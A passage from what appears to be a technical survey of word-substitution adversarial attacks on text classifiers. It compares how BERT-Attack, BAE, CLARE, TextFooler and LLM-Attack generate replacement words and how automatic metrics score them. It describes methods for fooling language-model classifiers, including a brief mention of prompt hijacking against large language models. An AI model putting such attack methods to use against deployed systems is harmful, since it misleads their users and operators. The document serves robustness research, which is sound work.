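| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 |

Leaving the word visible raised the number of synonyms in the right sense by three quarters, but they still made up only about one in 200 candidates. Even the counter-fitted vectors, which ignore the sentence, supplied more. These counts probably understate the quality of BERT's candidates. For example, BERT proposed "announces" for "sets" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". This would be a good replacement, but WordNet does not list the two verbs as synonyms. The sample may also favour the vectors, because it consists of words for which TextFooler had found a usable neighbour in its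 vector table.

The candidates for "sets" in that headline also differ in grammar. With the word visible, 22 of the 30 have the form of a third-person singular verb, including "announces", "establishes" and "specifies". None do when the word is hidden, and the candidates then include "google", "first", "estimated" and "the". Some of these could fit between "Second Private Team" and "Launch Date" in another headline, but not in this one. When the surrounding words don't determine a sentence's structure, the original word is the best clue to its grammar as well as its meaning.

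### Evidence from lexical substitution

Researchers in lexical substitution, the task of proposing words that could replace a given word in a sentence, had studied the same choice. They compare a system's proposals with substitutes that people suggested or approved. These tests measure the candidates more directly than an attack's success rate does, because they involve no target model.

Three studies found that language models suggest better substitutes when the input includes the original word. In *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models* (2020), including it improved the results of BERT and XLNet, another language model, by several percentage points. *Swords* (2021), which introduced a test set for the task, compared BERT's 50 most probable words with the original visible and hidden. Scores on all four measures were between 0.8 and 8.0 points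 higher when it was visible. *Always Keep your Target in Mind* (Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues, 2022) tested a wider range of language models and concluded that information about the original word substantially improves the substitutes if the method supplies it properly.

The word can also be partly hidden. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues proposed setting random parts of its vector to zero before BERT processes the sentence. *LexSubCon* (2021) reports that this worked better in its experiments than masking the word completely or leaving it unchanged. The benefit may depend on the test set, since *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings* (2022) found that partial masking helped on an older one, SemEval-07, but not on the one from *Swords*. Instead of using random zeros, *LexSubCon* mixes the word's vector with the average vector of its WordNet synonyms, to bring the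 input closer to the right meaning before the model makes its predictions.

### How BERT-Attack builds its candidates

Leaving every word visible also saves computation. BERT makes a prediction for every position each time it processes a text. If the attacker masks one word, only the prediction at the mask is useful, and the attacker has to run BERT again for the next word. BERT-Attack feeds in the unaltered text once and stores the top K predictions for every position. Chiang and Lee give K as 48.

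BERT-Attack then goes through the words in order of importance, up to a fixed percentage of the text. It removes stop words, and antonyms in sentiment tasks, from each word's list of candidates. It tries the remaining candidates one at a time and stops as soon as one flips the label. If none does, it keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, as BAE does. BERT-Attack can finish with fewer queries than BAE, but BAE may return a better text because it compares all the successful candidates and picks the one most similar to the original. BERT-Attack has no word-class filter. Li, Ma and colleagues argue that BERT's predictions make one unnecessary.

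Because BERT-Attack runs BERT only once, on the original text, its candidates do not reflect the changes it makes along the way. Suppose it replaces "rooms" with "room" in "The rooms were small". Its stored predictions for "were" are still based on a plural subject. BAE would account for the change at its next step because it runs BERT on the altered text. Such mismatches are less likely in long reviews, where BERT-Attack changes few words, often far apart.

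Its published output includes both smooth and clumsy swaps. In a long negative review of a television film, changing "story" to "plot" made the classifier label the review positive, and few readers would notice the difference. In another review, "I highly recommend it" became "i inordinately recommend it". "Inordinately" is an adverb of degree, as the sentence requires, but it means "excessively", and people do not use it with "recommend". A language model makes such unnatural word pairings less likely but does not rule them out.

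### Words in several pieces

BERT splits words that are missing from its vocabulary into sub-words, shorter pieces that are in the vocabulary. For example, it might split "flavorful" into "flavor" and "ful". A prediction for either position is then only a piece of a word, so the attack cannot use it as a replacement by itself.

BERT-Attack solves this problem by predicting each piece and combining the results. If a word has t pieces and BERT supplies K predictions for each, there are

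Kᵗ

possible combinations. With K = 48, that is 2,304 combinations for a word of two pieces and 110,592 for a word of three. The attack sends the combinations through BERT again to compute the perplexity of each, ranks them from the lowest perplexity to the highest, and keeps the first K. It then joins the pieces to form ordinary words.

The procedure lets the attack replace words it would otherwise have to skip, which matters because unusual words often convey much of a text's content. However, the replacement always has as many pieces as the original, so a common one-piece synonym cannot replace a two-piece word. The ranking also relies on perplexity alone, with no dictionary check, so a combination of plausible pieces may not be an English word.

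Li, Ma and colleagues ran the attack without the sub-word step to measure its contribution, which was modest on both datasets tested. Without the step, the classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp reviews and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MNLI, a textual entailment dataset. The share of words changed on MNLI also rose, from 7.9% to 9.3%. The altered texts were slightly more similar to the originals with the step than without it, as measured by average USE similarity.

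### CLARE

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a third attack of this kind, CLARE. It masks words, as BAE does, but it uses a smaller version of RoBERTa and has three operations, which replace a word, insert one, or merge two adjacent words into one.

If xᵢ is the word at position i and ___ marks the mask, the model receives one of these inputs:

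- Replace: x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ ___ xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ
- Insert: x₁ … xᵢ ___ xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ
- Merge: x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ ___ xᵢ₊₂ … xₙ

A replacement keeps the text the same length, an insertion adds one word and a merge removes one. If the model fills the merged gap with one of the two original words, the merge just deletes the other, as when "New York" becomes "York". Li, Zhang and colleagues allow merges only within noun phrases because this gives more grammatical results.

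They illustrate the operations with a news item about the resignation of "the government's cybersecurity chief".

| Operation | Input to the model | Some of the top candidates | One possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | the government's ___ chief | security, surveillance, encryption | the government's surveillance chief |
| Insert | the government's cybersecurity ___ chief | technology, defense, intelligence | the government's cybersecurity defense chief |
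| Merge | the government's ___ | chief, consultant, scientist | the government's consultant |

All three results are natural phrases. The merge loses the most information because it replaces two words with one. TextFooler could not replace "cybersecurity" because the word was missing from its vector table. A masked model does not need an entry for the word it replaces, so it can also replace new words and technical terms.

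CLARE does not take a fixed number of predictions. A word v enters the candidate set Z only if the model gives it a probability above k and the altered text x̃ᵥ is similar enough to the original x:

Z = {v ∈ V : P(v | x̃) > k and Sim(x, x̃ᵥ) > ℓ}

Here x̃ is the masked text, and Sim is USE similarity in a 15-word window. Chiang and Lee list k as 0.005 and ℓ as 0.7, and report an average of 42 candidates. The size of the set varies with the sentence. Many adjectives could follow "The restaurant service was", but only one or two words may fit the gap in "suspension of ___". If no word qualifies, CLARE drops that operation at that position. BERT-Attack also worked with a probability cut-off on IMDB reviews, but this reduced the average number of queries only from 454 to 440, while accuracy under attack rose from 11.4% to 12.4%.

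From each set, CLARE picks the word that gives the correct label the lowest probability. At every position, it does this for all three operations and keeps the most damaging one. It then applies these changes, starting with the most damaging, until the label flips or it reaches a limit. CLARE thus ranks positions by the effect of the best available change, much as PWWS does with WordNet synonyms. BAE and BERT-Attack rank them by the effect of removing the word, which may be large even when no good replacement exists. CLARE allows only one change per position, so it cannot merge "New York" into "Seattle" and then replace "Seattle" with "Boston".

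CLARE succeeded on 66.7% of AG News items when limited to replacement, compared with 63.4% for BERT-Attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to CLARE's better ranking, but the two attacks also use different language models and different rules for admitting candidates. With all three of its operations, CLARE succeeded on 79.1%.

In a further experiment to isolate the language model's effect, Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the probability threshold and drew 200 random words from the vocabulary for each position, keeping the similarity check. The success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, but the perplexity of the altered texts nearly doubled, from 86.0 to 162.8, and the number of added grammatical errors rose from 0.17 to 0.71 per text. The language model therefore lowered the success rate by excluding words that would have misled the classifier, but it made the altered texts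 more fluent.

### Attacking BERT with BERT

Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BAE-R, which uses BERT to generate replacements, usually did better than TextFooler against older types of network, but TextFooler was sometimes stronger against a BERT classifier. They suspect that BERT's own predictions do little to change the internal representations of a classifier that started from the same parameters.

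Li, Zhang and colleagues make a similar conjecture after running CLARE with different language models against a BERT classifier. With BERT generating the candidates, the attack succeeded on 78.4% of AG News items and changed 8.3% of the words. With the smaller RoBERTa, it succeeded on 79.1% and changed 6.1%. The success rates are almost equal, so using BERT for both the attack and the classifier hinders the attack slightly at most. The larger number of changes with BERT may also have another cause, because RoBERTa was trained differently in several ways.

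### Computing time

A language model generates candidates for one position in one text, so the attacker cannot store the list for "poor" and reuse it in the next review, which a static attack allows. Roth and colleagues list this as a disadvantage of language models, along with their memory use and the time they take to generate replacements. They still judge that the better quality usually outweighs these disadvantages.

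Attacks differ in how often they run the language model. BERT-Attack runs it once for the whole text, and then again only to rank combinations of sub-words. BAE runs it once for each word it tries to replace. CLARE needs up to three predictions for every position before it makes its first change. On a single graphics card, CLARE took about seven seconds per AG News item, and about twice as long with the standard-sized RoBERTa.

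In Li, Ma and colleagues' test on IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack was faster than the static attacks, even though it uses a language model. The table also lists the average number of queries they report for the same dataset.

| Attack | Seconds per review | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack without sub-words | 14.2 | no figure |
| BERT-Attack | 16.0 | 454 |
| TextFooler | 42.4 | 1,134 |
| Genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues | 2,582.0 | 6,493 |

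Li, Ma and colleagues say BERT-Attack is faster because it makes fewer queries to the target model and does not run a sentence encoder or a second language model to score each altered text. Dividing queries by time gives about 28 per second for BERT-Attack and 27 for TextFooler, so the number of queries seems to matter more in that comparison. The genetic algorithm made only 2.5 queries per second, which is consistent with extra scoring models slowing an attack, since it uses a language model to check its candidates.

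BERT-Attack saved time by finding a successful change sooner and by leaving out checks, so the test does not show that contextual candidates are faster to produce than static ones. A contextual attack that scores every candidate with a sentence encoder, as BAE does, would save less time.

### Short texts

A short text gives a masked language model little context for predicting a hidden word. In a long restaurant review, other sentences may mention a rude waiter or a cold meal, which makes "terrible" more probable than "excellent" as a description of the service. The single sentence "The restaurant service was poor" contains no such clue once the attacker hides its last word.

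Li, Ma and colleagues expected contextual replacements to be less reasonable in very short texts. In entailment tasks, where a model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, they therefore preferred to attack the premise, which is the longer sentence. In SNLI, an entailment dataset, hypotheses average 8 words and premises 18. BERT-Attack's altered hypotheses had an average USE similarity of 0.40 to the originals, compared with 0.45 for TextFooler's. For premises, BERT-Attack was slightly ahead, at 0.55 against 0.54. The same pattern appeared in both parts of MNLI, another entailment dataset. These results fit the expectation but don't confirm it, because hypotheses and premises differ in more than length. Li, Ma and colleagues propose combining BERT-Attack with synonym replacement to cover short texts.

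Short texts can also make an attack less effective for reasons unrelated to its candidate words. In *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023) attacked systems that find the names of people, organisations and places in a text. They replaced words around the names with either random WordNet synonyms or RoBERTa's predictions for the masked word. The RoBERTa replacements were generally more effective, but the resulting texts were slightly less similar to the originals. Both methods were less effective on a collection of short texts full of misspellings. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the target model being unable to rely much on context in such texts, so that changing the context affects its output less.

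## Why a fluent replacement can change the meaning, and how methods correct for it

A masked language model scores each word by how probable it is in the gap, but an attacker needs a word that preserves the sentence's meaning. "Good" and "bad" are both common after "The food was", so the model gives both a high probability, even though swapping one for the other reverses the meaning.

Sister terms, which name different members of the same category, cause the same problem. "Monday" and "Tuesday" fit most of the same sentences, as do "waiter" and "chef". Arefyev and colleagues point out that the best kind of substitute depends on the task. In an attack, a more general word may do little harm. For example, changing "salmon" to "fish" in a restaurant review keeps the review true, while changing it to "trout" makes the review describe a different dish.

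Some published attacks replace a word with its antonym. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) gives an example from SST-2 in which a reviewer calls it "a bad sign" that a director's guidelines for his actors are cleverer than the film. BAE changed "bad" to "good", and a BERT classifier went from 97% confidence that the review was negative to 95% confidence that it was positive. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives further examples of BAE's output, in which "some fine acting" became "some bad acting" and "this silly film" became "this wonderful film". These phrases are all good English, but their meaning has changed, so a classifier that changes its label in response has not clearly made a mistake.

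Some papers call a masked language model's predictions synonyms. In *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024), the "synonyms" are the top 50 predictions of AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, and a sentence encoder then compares the altered text with the original. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks large language models that answer questions. The attack chooses a word BERT ranks higher when the altered text is too different from the original, and a lower-ranked word when it is too similar. This assumes that more probable words are closer in meaning to the original word, which is wrong when an antonym ranks near the top.

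How strongly an attack favours antonyms depends on how it chooses among candidates. Suppose an attack replaces "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", and the probability of the negative class falls to 0.02 with "excellent" and 0.47 with "inferior". CLARE picks the word that lowers the probability of the correct label most, so it would choose "excellent" if both words were in its candidate set. BERT-Attack stops at the first word that flips the label, so without an antonym filter it would choose "excellent" if that word came first in its list. BAE would choose the word that a sentence encoder scores as keeping the text closer to the original, but such encoders are bad at telling antonyms from synonyms.

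### What the candidate sets contain

Chiang and Lee sorted the words in their 30-word candidate sets into five groups: synonyms that match the original word's meaning in the sentence, synonyms for its other meanings, antonyms, other forms of the word, and everything else. The table gives the average number of words in three of these groups.

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms in the sense in use | Antonyms | Everything else |
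|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

With the word hidden, 100 candidate sets would contain about eight synonyms in the right sense and six antonyms. Leaving the word visible raises these numbers to 14 and nine, because the original word makes related words more probable, including its opposite. For "private" in the headline about a "Second Private Team", BERT's list included "public" only when "private" was visible. The counter-fitted vectors supplied no antonyms.

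These averages come from AG News. Many words in news items, such as "company" or "rocket", have no opposite, but reviews contain many adjectives that have one. Antonyms are therefore probably more common among the candidate replacements in an attack on a sentiment classifier.

Antonyms are also less useful to the search in news. Chiang and Lee found eight antonyms among the 2,380 words that BAE replaced in AG News items to mislead a BERT classifier. That is 0.34% of the replacements, compared with 0.2% of the candidates that BERT proposed with the word hidden. The numbers are too small to show that the search favors antonyms, and there is little reason to expect it to, because reports of rising and falling share prices are both business news. In a review, replacing an important adjective with its antonym changes the sentiment that the classifier is meant to detect.

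More than 90% of the candidates from each source belong to the last group, "everything else". This group includes good substitutes that WordNet does not list, such as "announces" for "sets" in the earlier example. *BERT-based Lexical Substitution* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives another example, in which someone finds a wine "too strong to drink". The paper treats "powerful" as a valid replacement for "strong", but the WordNet synonyms it shows are "hard", "solid", "stiff" and "firm".

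Chiang and Lee acknowledge that no human raters checked the last group. They refer readers to the candidate sets they printed for four words from one headline. Most of these candidates are useless, such as "google" and "baltimore" for "private". But BERT's candidates for "team" also included "crew" and "group", and either would roughly preserve the headline's meaning, whether or not WordNet lists it.

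Chiang and Lee require a substitute to be listed as a synonym in WordNet, arguing that a word that fails even this minimum test is unlikely to be valid. "Powerful" shows that this requirement is too strict. The true share of usable candidates is therefore probably higher than their figures suggest, but measuring the difference would require human ratings. They made one allowance for BERT, reducing its predictions to their dictionary forms so that "defines" would match the synonym "define".

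WordNet is also a poor basis for comparing PWWS with other attacks, because PWWS has the advantage of taking its candidates from WordNet. In AG News items altered to mislead BERT, synonyms in the right sense made up at least 16% of the words PWWS chose. The shares were much lower, and almost the same, for TextFooler (0.8%) and BAE (0.9%), which do not take their candidates from WordNet.

### Fit and closeness as separate scores

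An attack can separately measure how well a word fits the sentence and how close it is to the original word, and require a minimum score on each. The table shows both tests for five possible replacements for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", using invented scores. Fit is the probability that BERT assigns to the word when "poor" is hidden, and the minimum is 0.005, as in CLARE. Closeness is the cosine similarity to "poor" among counter-fitted vectors, and the minimum is 0.5, as in TextAttack's version of TextFooler.

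| Candidate | Fit | Closeness | Passes on fit | Passes on closeness | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.12 | 0.05 | yes | no | no |
| slow | 0.03 | 0.20 | yes | no | no |
| terrible | 0.02 | 0.58 | yes | yes | yes |
| inferior | 0.006 | 0.61 | yes | yes | yes |
| broke | 0.0002 | 0.72 | no | yes | no |

If a replacement for "poor" only has to fit the sentence, the candidates include "excellent", which reverses the meaning, and "slow", which makes a different complaint. Checking only that the replacement is close in meaning to "poor" would allow "broke", which belongs to another sense of the word. Only "terrible" and "inferior" pass both tests.

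This improvement leaves the attacker with fewer words to choose from. In the earlier example, "terrible" made the classifier more confident in the correct label, so "inferior" is the only useful word left.

### Antonym lists

The simplest correction is to remove the original word's known antonyms from the model's predictions. BAE and BERT-Attack both do this in sentiment tasks. In the example, this would remove only "excellent".

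Differences between versions of BAE may explain the antonyms in its published output. You and Lowd used TextAttack's version. The only constraint on meaning or grammar that Chiang and Lee list for BAE is a minimum sentence similarity. If TextAttack's version has no antonym filter, nothing specifically prevents it from changing "bad" to "good".

Even a working antonym filter would miss many reversals, because words can express opposite judgements without being antonyms. "Silly" and "wonderful" are not standard opposites, but swapping one for the other turns a complaint about a film into praise. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a viewer who loves science fiction says such films are usually "underfunded", and BAE changes the word to "ridiculous". An antonym list also misses sister terms.

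Counter-fitted vectors have the same gap, because counter-fitting separates opposites but not related words such as the names of neighbouring countries. Chiang and Lee counted only two antonyms among more than 175,000 replacements that TextFooler, which uses these vectors, made in AG News items to mislead four target models. But in one item, TextFooler changed "Singapore" to "Malaysia".

### A minimum word-vector similarity

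A broader test compares each predicted word with the original in a table of word vectors and discards it if the two are too far apart. Chiang and Lee list a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 for A2T, without distinguishing the version that takes candidates from counter-fitted vectors from the one that uses BERT. Applied to BERT's predictions, the test gives the candidate set

Z = {v ∈ top-K(x) : cos(v, w) ≥ δ}

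where top-K(x) is the set of the K most probable predictions for that position in text x, w is the original word, and δ is the minimum similarity.

Chiang and Lee measured how well such a threshold separates right-sense synonyms from other words in the counter-fitted vectors. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing.

| Words to separate from right-sense synonyms | Area under the curve |
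|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the original word | 0.433 |

The word-vector similarity test is therefore good at removing antonyms and unrelated words, which a masked model often proposes. It is poor at removing synonyms for a different sense of the original word, because each word has only one vector for all its senses. It is worse than guessing at removing other forms of the original word, because a form such as "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the similarity threshold therefore increases the ratio of these forms to synonyms among the words that remain.

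A language model can make up for some of these weaknesses. It usually gives a low probability to "broke" as a description of service, and to "recommends" where the grammar requires "recommend". So combining the two tests makes more sense than making either one stricter.

But the combination also rules out good substitutes that the language model could propose but the vector table places far from the original word. Every word in Z has a vector close to that of the original, so a static attack with the same threshold and a long enough list of neighbours would have found it too. In effect, the language model only picks words that suit the sentence from a static list. The test also cannot measure the similarity of a word that is missing from the table, such as "cybersecurity" in CLARE's example.

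### Mixing predictions with neighbours

Instead of requiring candidates to pass both tests, an attack can draw them from both sources. Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, do this with an attack that makes random changes to a text and accepts or rejects each one. When it replaces a word, it draws the new word v from a mixture of three probability distributions:

p(v) = a₁ p_model(v) + a₂ p_top(v) + a₃ p_near(v)

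The first is the masked language model's distribution over its vocabulary. The second divides probability equally among the model's top k predictions, and the third divides it equally among the original word's k nearest neighbours in BERT's word vectors. Ni and colleagues set the weights to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the two distributions based on predictions together receive half the total weight and the neighbours receive the other half.

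Suppose that k is 4, "excellent" and "terrible" are among the model's top four predictions, and "terrible" and "broke" are among the four nearest neighbours. With the fit scores from the earlier table, the probabilities are:

- excellent: 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.112
- terrible: 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.227
- broke: 0.1 × 0.0002 + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.125

"Terrible" is about twice as likely as either of the others because it appears on both lists, but the attack would still draw "excellent" or "broke" nearly a quarter of the time. A mixture only makes words that fail one condition less likely, whereas setting a minimum score for each condition excludes them.

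The acceptance step can then reject a bad draw. It scores each altered text x′ in proportion to

R + λ Sem(x′, x)

where R measures how far the attack has misled the classifier, Sem is USE similarity to the original text x, and λ sets the weight of similarity. R equals 1 minus the probability of the correct class until that probability falls to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. After that, R stays at 1 − 1/K. In a two-class sentiment task, "excellent" and "inferior" would both reach the limit of 0.5, even though "excellent" has a much larger effect on the classifier. The antonym therefore gains no further advantage from its effect, and similarity decides between the two.

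This reduces the incentive to choose antonyms but doesn't remove it, because the attack returns the text with the fewest changes from the successful ones it collects. A single antonym may flip a sentiment label that would otherwise take two or three milder replacements.

Ni and colleagues also compared candidate sources using the same attack on a neural network trained on AG News. The table gives results for four of the sources they tested.

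| Candidate source | Success rate | USE similarity | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 55.1% | 0.723 | 15.1% | 260 | 0.21 |
| Nearest neighbours | 72.9% | 0.770 | 14.0% | 201 | 0.19 |
| Masked language model | 81.1% | 0.703 | 15.3% | 178 | 0.17 |
| Model and neighbours | 93.1% | 0.822 | 10.3% | 133 | 0.13 |

The masked model alone produced texts with lower perplexity than the neighbours alone, which indicates that they were more fluent, but they were less similar to the originals. This is an expected trade-off between fitting the context and staying close to the original. The mixture did better than either source on every measure. Part of its advantage may come from having more words to choose from, which makes it easier to find one that flips the label with few other changes.

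These are automatic scores for one dataset and one classifier, without human ratings. The neighbours come from BERT's own vectors, which have not been adjusted to separate antonyms. In one published example, the attack changed "often-deadly boring" in a film review to "often-harmful boring". "Harmful" is related to the literal sense of "deadly", but the reviewer meant that the film was extremely dull.

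### Scores from lexical substitution

Zhou and colleagues designed their method to find good substitutes, not to mislead a classifier. They found that BERT gives about 99.99% of the probability to the original word when it is visible, and they considered it unreliable to rank substitutes by the remaining 0.01%. When "strong" was hidden in the sentence about the wine that was "too strong to drink", BERT's suggestions included "hot", "thick" and "sweet".

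Their compromise is to hide the word partly, by setting a random 30% of the numbers in its input vector to zero. The method takes 50 candidates and gives each a proposal score:

s_p(v) = log [ P(v | x̃) / (1 − P(w | x̃)) ]

Here x̃ is the text with the original word w partly hidden. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect their ranking. Dividing by it gives each candidate's share of the probability not assigned to the original word.

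The method then puts each candidate into the sentence and runs BERT again to see how much the representation of the whole sentence changes. BERT computes a vector for every word that depends on the surrounding text. The validation score is a weighted average of the cosine similarities between these vectors before and after the swap:

s_v(v) = Σᵢ αᵢ cos(hᵢ, h′ᵢ)

where hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the vectors of the i-th word in the two versions. The weight αᵢ is larger for words that BERT's attention mechanism links more strongly to the replaced word. The final score is

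s(v) = s_v(v) + 0.01 s_p(v)

In the wine sentence, the validation scores are 0.86 for "hot", 0.92 for "tough" and 0.93 for "powerful". The vectors for "tough" and "powerful" are equally similar to the vector for "strong" (0.91), so only the comparison of whole sentences separates them. The proposal score has such a small weight that, if the logarithm is natural, "hot" would have to be about 1,100 times as probable as "powerful" to make up the 0.07 difference. Closeness therefore usually outweighs fit in the final ranking.

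Zhou and colleagues tested the method on LS07 and LS14, two collections of sentences with substitutes suggested by people. They also tested versions of the method with parts removed. The table shows how often the highest-ranked candidate was one of those suggestions.

| Source of candidates | Ranking | LS07 | LS14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word hidden | proposal score | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| BERT, word visible | proposal score | 9.2% | 11.2% |
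| BERT, word partly hidden | proposal score | 13.1% | 14.3% |
| WordNet | validation score | 42.8% | 46.3% |
| BERT, word hidden | validation score | 43.3% | 47.1% |
| BERT, word visible | validation score | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| BERT, word partly hidden | both scores | 51.1% | 56.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the validation score. Adding it to the partly hidden version raised the LS07 result from 13.1% to 51.1%. With the score included, the choice between hidden, visible and partly hidden words changed the result by only a few points. However, the first three rows may understate how well BERT performs on its own. *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches* (2020) reports experiments that contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that BERT alone does poorly at this task.

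In these results, BERT's candidates lead to a good substitute at least as often as WordNet's when people supply the correct answers and the ranking method is the same. This is consistent with Chiang and Lee's counts, in which most of BERT's candidates are bad, because a lexical substitution system needs only one good word and ranks the rest below it. An attack searches the same list for a word that changes the classifier's answer, so each bad candidate that remains gives it another chance to succeed with a poor replacement.

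For this reason, an attacker could not use the ranking alone and would also need a minimum score to exclude bad candidates before the search. In the wine example, a cut-off between "tough" and "powerful" would have to fall in the narrow range between 0.92 and 0.93. The method also has to run BERT again for each of the 50 candidates, which would slow down an attack that replaces many words.

### Synonyms from a large language model

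A large language model can follow instructions, so an attacker can ask it directly for words that keep the meaning. Wang and colleagues do this in LLM-Attack, which uses ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese model from 2023. They give the model the current sentence and the word to replace, and ask for synonyms that preserve the sentence's meaning, syntax and grammar, ranked by how similar the new sentence would be to the old one. The model supplies 15 candidates per word.

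The rest of LLM-Attack resembles earlier attacks. It works through the words in order of importance and can change at most 40% of the text. Candidates must be the same part of speech as the original and close to it in word-vector space. The attack does not replace pronouns or the names of people, places and companies, because changing these often alters the meaning or breaks the grammar. It also requires a USE similarity of at least 0.9, mainly to catch replies that contain something other than a list of words.

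Wang and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers on 500 texts from each of three review datasets. They ran TextFooler and BAE with their original settings and again with LLM-Attack's constraints. Two people then judged texts that had fooled the classifiers in the constrained attacks. The last two columns show how often the judges' label matched the correct one and how often they thought a computer had altered the text.

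| Attack | Success on MR | Success on IMDB | Success on Yelp | Human label correct | Judged altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original settings | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% | not tested | not tested |
| BAE, original settings | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% | not tested | not tested |
| TextFooler, LLM-Attack's constraints | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| BAE, LLM-Attack's constraints | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% | 77.2% | 39.1% |
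| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% | 89.1% | 13.0% |

The constraints removed a larger share of BAE's successes than of TextFooler's on all three datasets. On Yelp, they removed 64% of BAE's successes and 30% of TextFooler's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to TextFooler already having a limit on word-vector distance. If so, many of BAE's original successes depended on words far in meaning from the ones they replaced. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of this limit, because the minimum sentence similarity and the protection of names and pronouns changed at the same time.

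With the same constraints, LLM-Attack succeeded more often than BAE but less often than TextFooler, though its texts were of higher quality than TextFooler's. The evaluators chose the correct label for 90.2% of the original texts and almost as often for LLM-Attack's, and they seldom suspected that a computer had altered LLM-Attack's texts. Because the constraints were the same, the difference probably comes largely from the candidate words.

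The human evidence is limited. All the percentages are consistent with 92 judgements per attack, which would mean two people judged the same 46 texts. If so, LLM-Attack's lead over TextFooler in correct labels is only ten judgements. The difference in suspicion is 40 judgements, which is less likely to be due to chance, but the two evaluators may share habits that other readers don't.

Wang and colleagues' own example shows that the prompt does not guarantee natural English. In the original review, viewers would be "rewarded with some fine acting". BAE changed "fine" to "bad", TextFooler produced "recompense with some wondrous acting", and LLM-Attack changed "rewarded" to "advantaged". Both evaluators preferred the LLM-Attack version. It is grammatical and keeps the meaning, but an English-speaking reviewer would be unlikely to write "advantaged with some fine acting".

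## Automatic measures of grammar, fluency and meaning

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most papers on word-substitution attacks use automatic scores to evaluate most of their altered texts. Many attacks also use the same scores as constraints, which affects how strong a good score is as evidence.

### Share of words changed

The simplest measure divides the number of replaced words by the length of the text. For attacks that also insert words, Garg and Ramakrishnan add the insertions to the count. Li, Ma and colleagues report this measure, reasoning that fewer changes generally keep the meaning more consistent.

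The measure gives every replacement the same weight. In "The restaurant service was poor", changing "poor" to either "inferior" or "excellent" alters 20% of the words. Singh gives an example from a film review in which BAE replaced two fewer words than Singh's own attack, but its replacements were worse. BAE changed "powerful" to "short" and "portray" to "appear", while Singh's attack used "emphatic" and "describes".

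The same percentage can also mean more or fewer words, depending on the length of the text. In TREC, a set of short questions, a 50% change is three or four words. BERT-Attack changed 1.1% of the words in a collection of real and fake news articles, which is about ten words per article because the articles average 885 words.

### Word-vector similarity

Attacks use cosine similarity mainly as a constraint, requiring the vectors of each replacement and the original word to have a minimum similarity.

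In the test described in the previous section, Chiang and Lee used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well such a minimum works. At a given threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that are accepted. Suppose there are only two words to sort, "inferior", with a similarity of 0.61 to "poor", and "broke", with 0.72. A threshold of 0.5 accepts both, so recall is 1 and precision is 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 accepts only "broke", which has the wrong sense, so both fall to 0. The area under the curve summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds.

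The area was 0.980 for antonyms, 0.627 for synonyms in another sense and 0.433 for other forms of the original word, so a stricter threshold should favour other forms of the word. Chiang and Lee's analysis of TextFooler-Adj supports this. TextFooler-Adj is a stricter version of TextFooler whose thresholds Morris and colleagues tuned to human judgement, raising the minimum word-vector similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. The table shows what the two attacks substituted in AG News items to mislead a BERT classifier.

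| Type of replacement | TextFooler | TextFooler-Adj |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense in use | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Synonym in another sense | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Another form of the same word | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| None of these | 90.9% | 42.9% |

The stricter version chose right-sense synonyms about five times as often, but other forms of the same word nearly nine times as often. In one news item, it changed "Recall Vote" in the headline to "Recall Voted" and later changed "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". The word-vector threshold may not be the only cause, because TextFooler-Adj also raised the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and that measure also gives high scores to other forms of the same word.

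### Sentence-encoder similarity

The similarity a sentence encoder measures depends on how much of the text it reads and which earlier version of the text the attack compares with the new one. Chiang and Lee list the settings of several attacks, taken partly from the code in TextAttack.

| Attack | Encoder | Text compared | Earlier version | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | USE | 15-word window | original | 0.878 |
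| TextFooler-Adj | USE | 15-word window | original | 0.98 |
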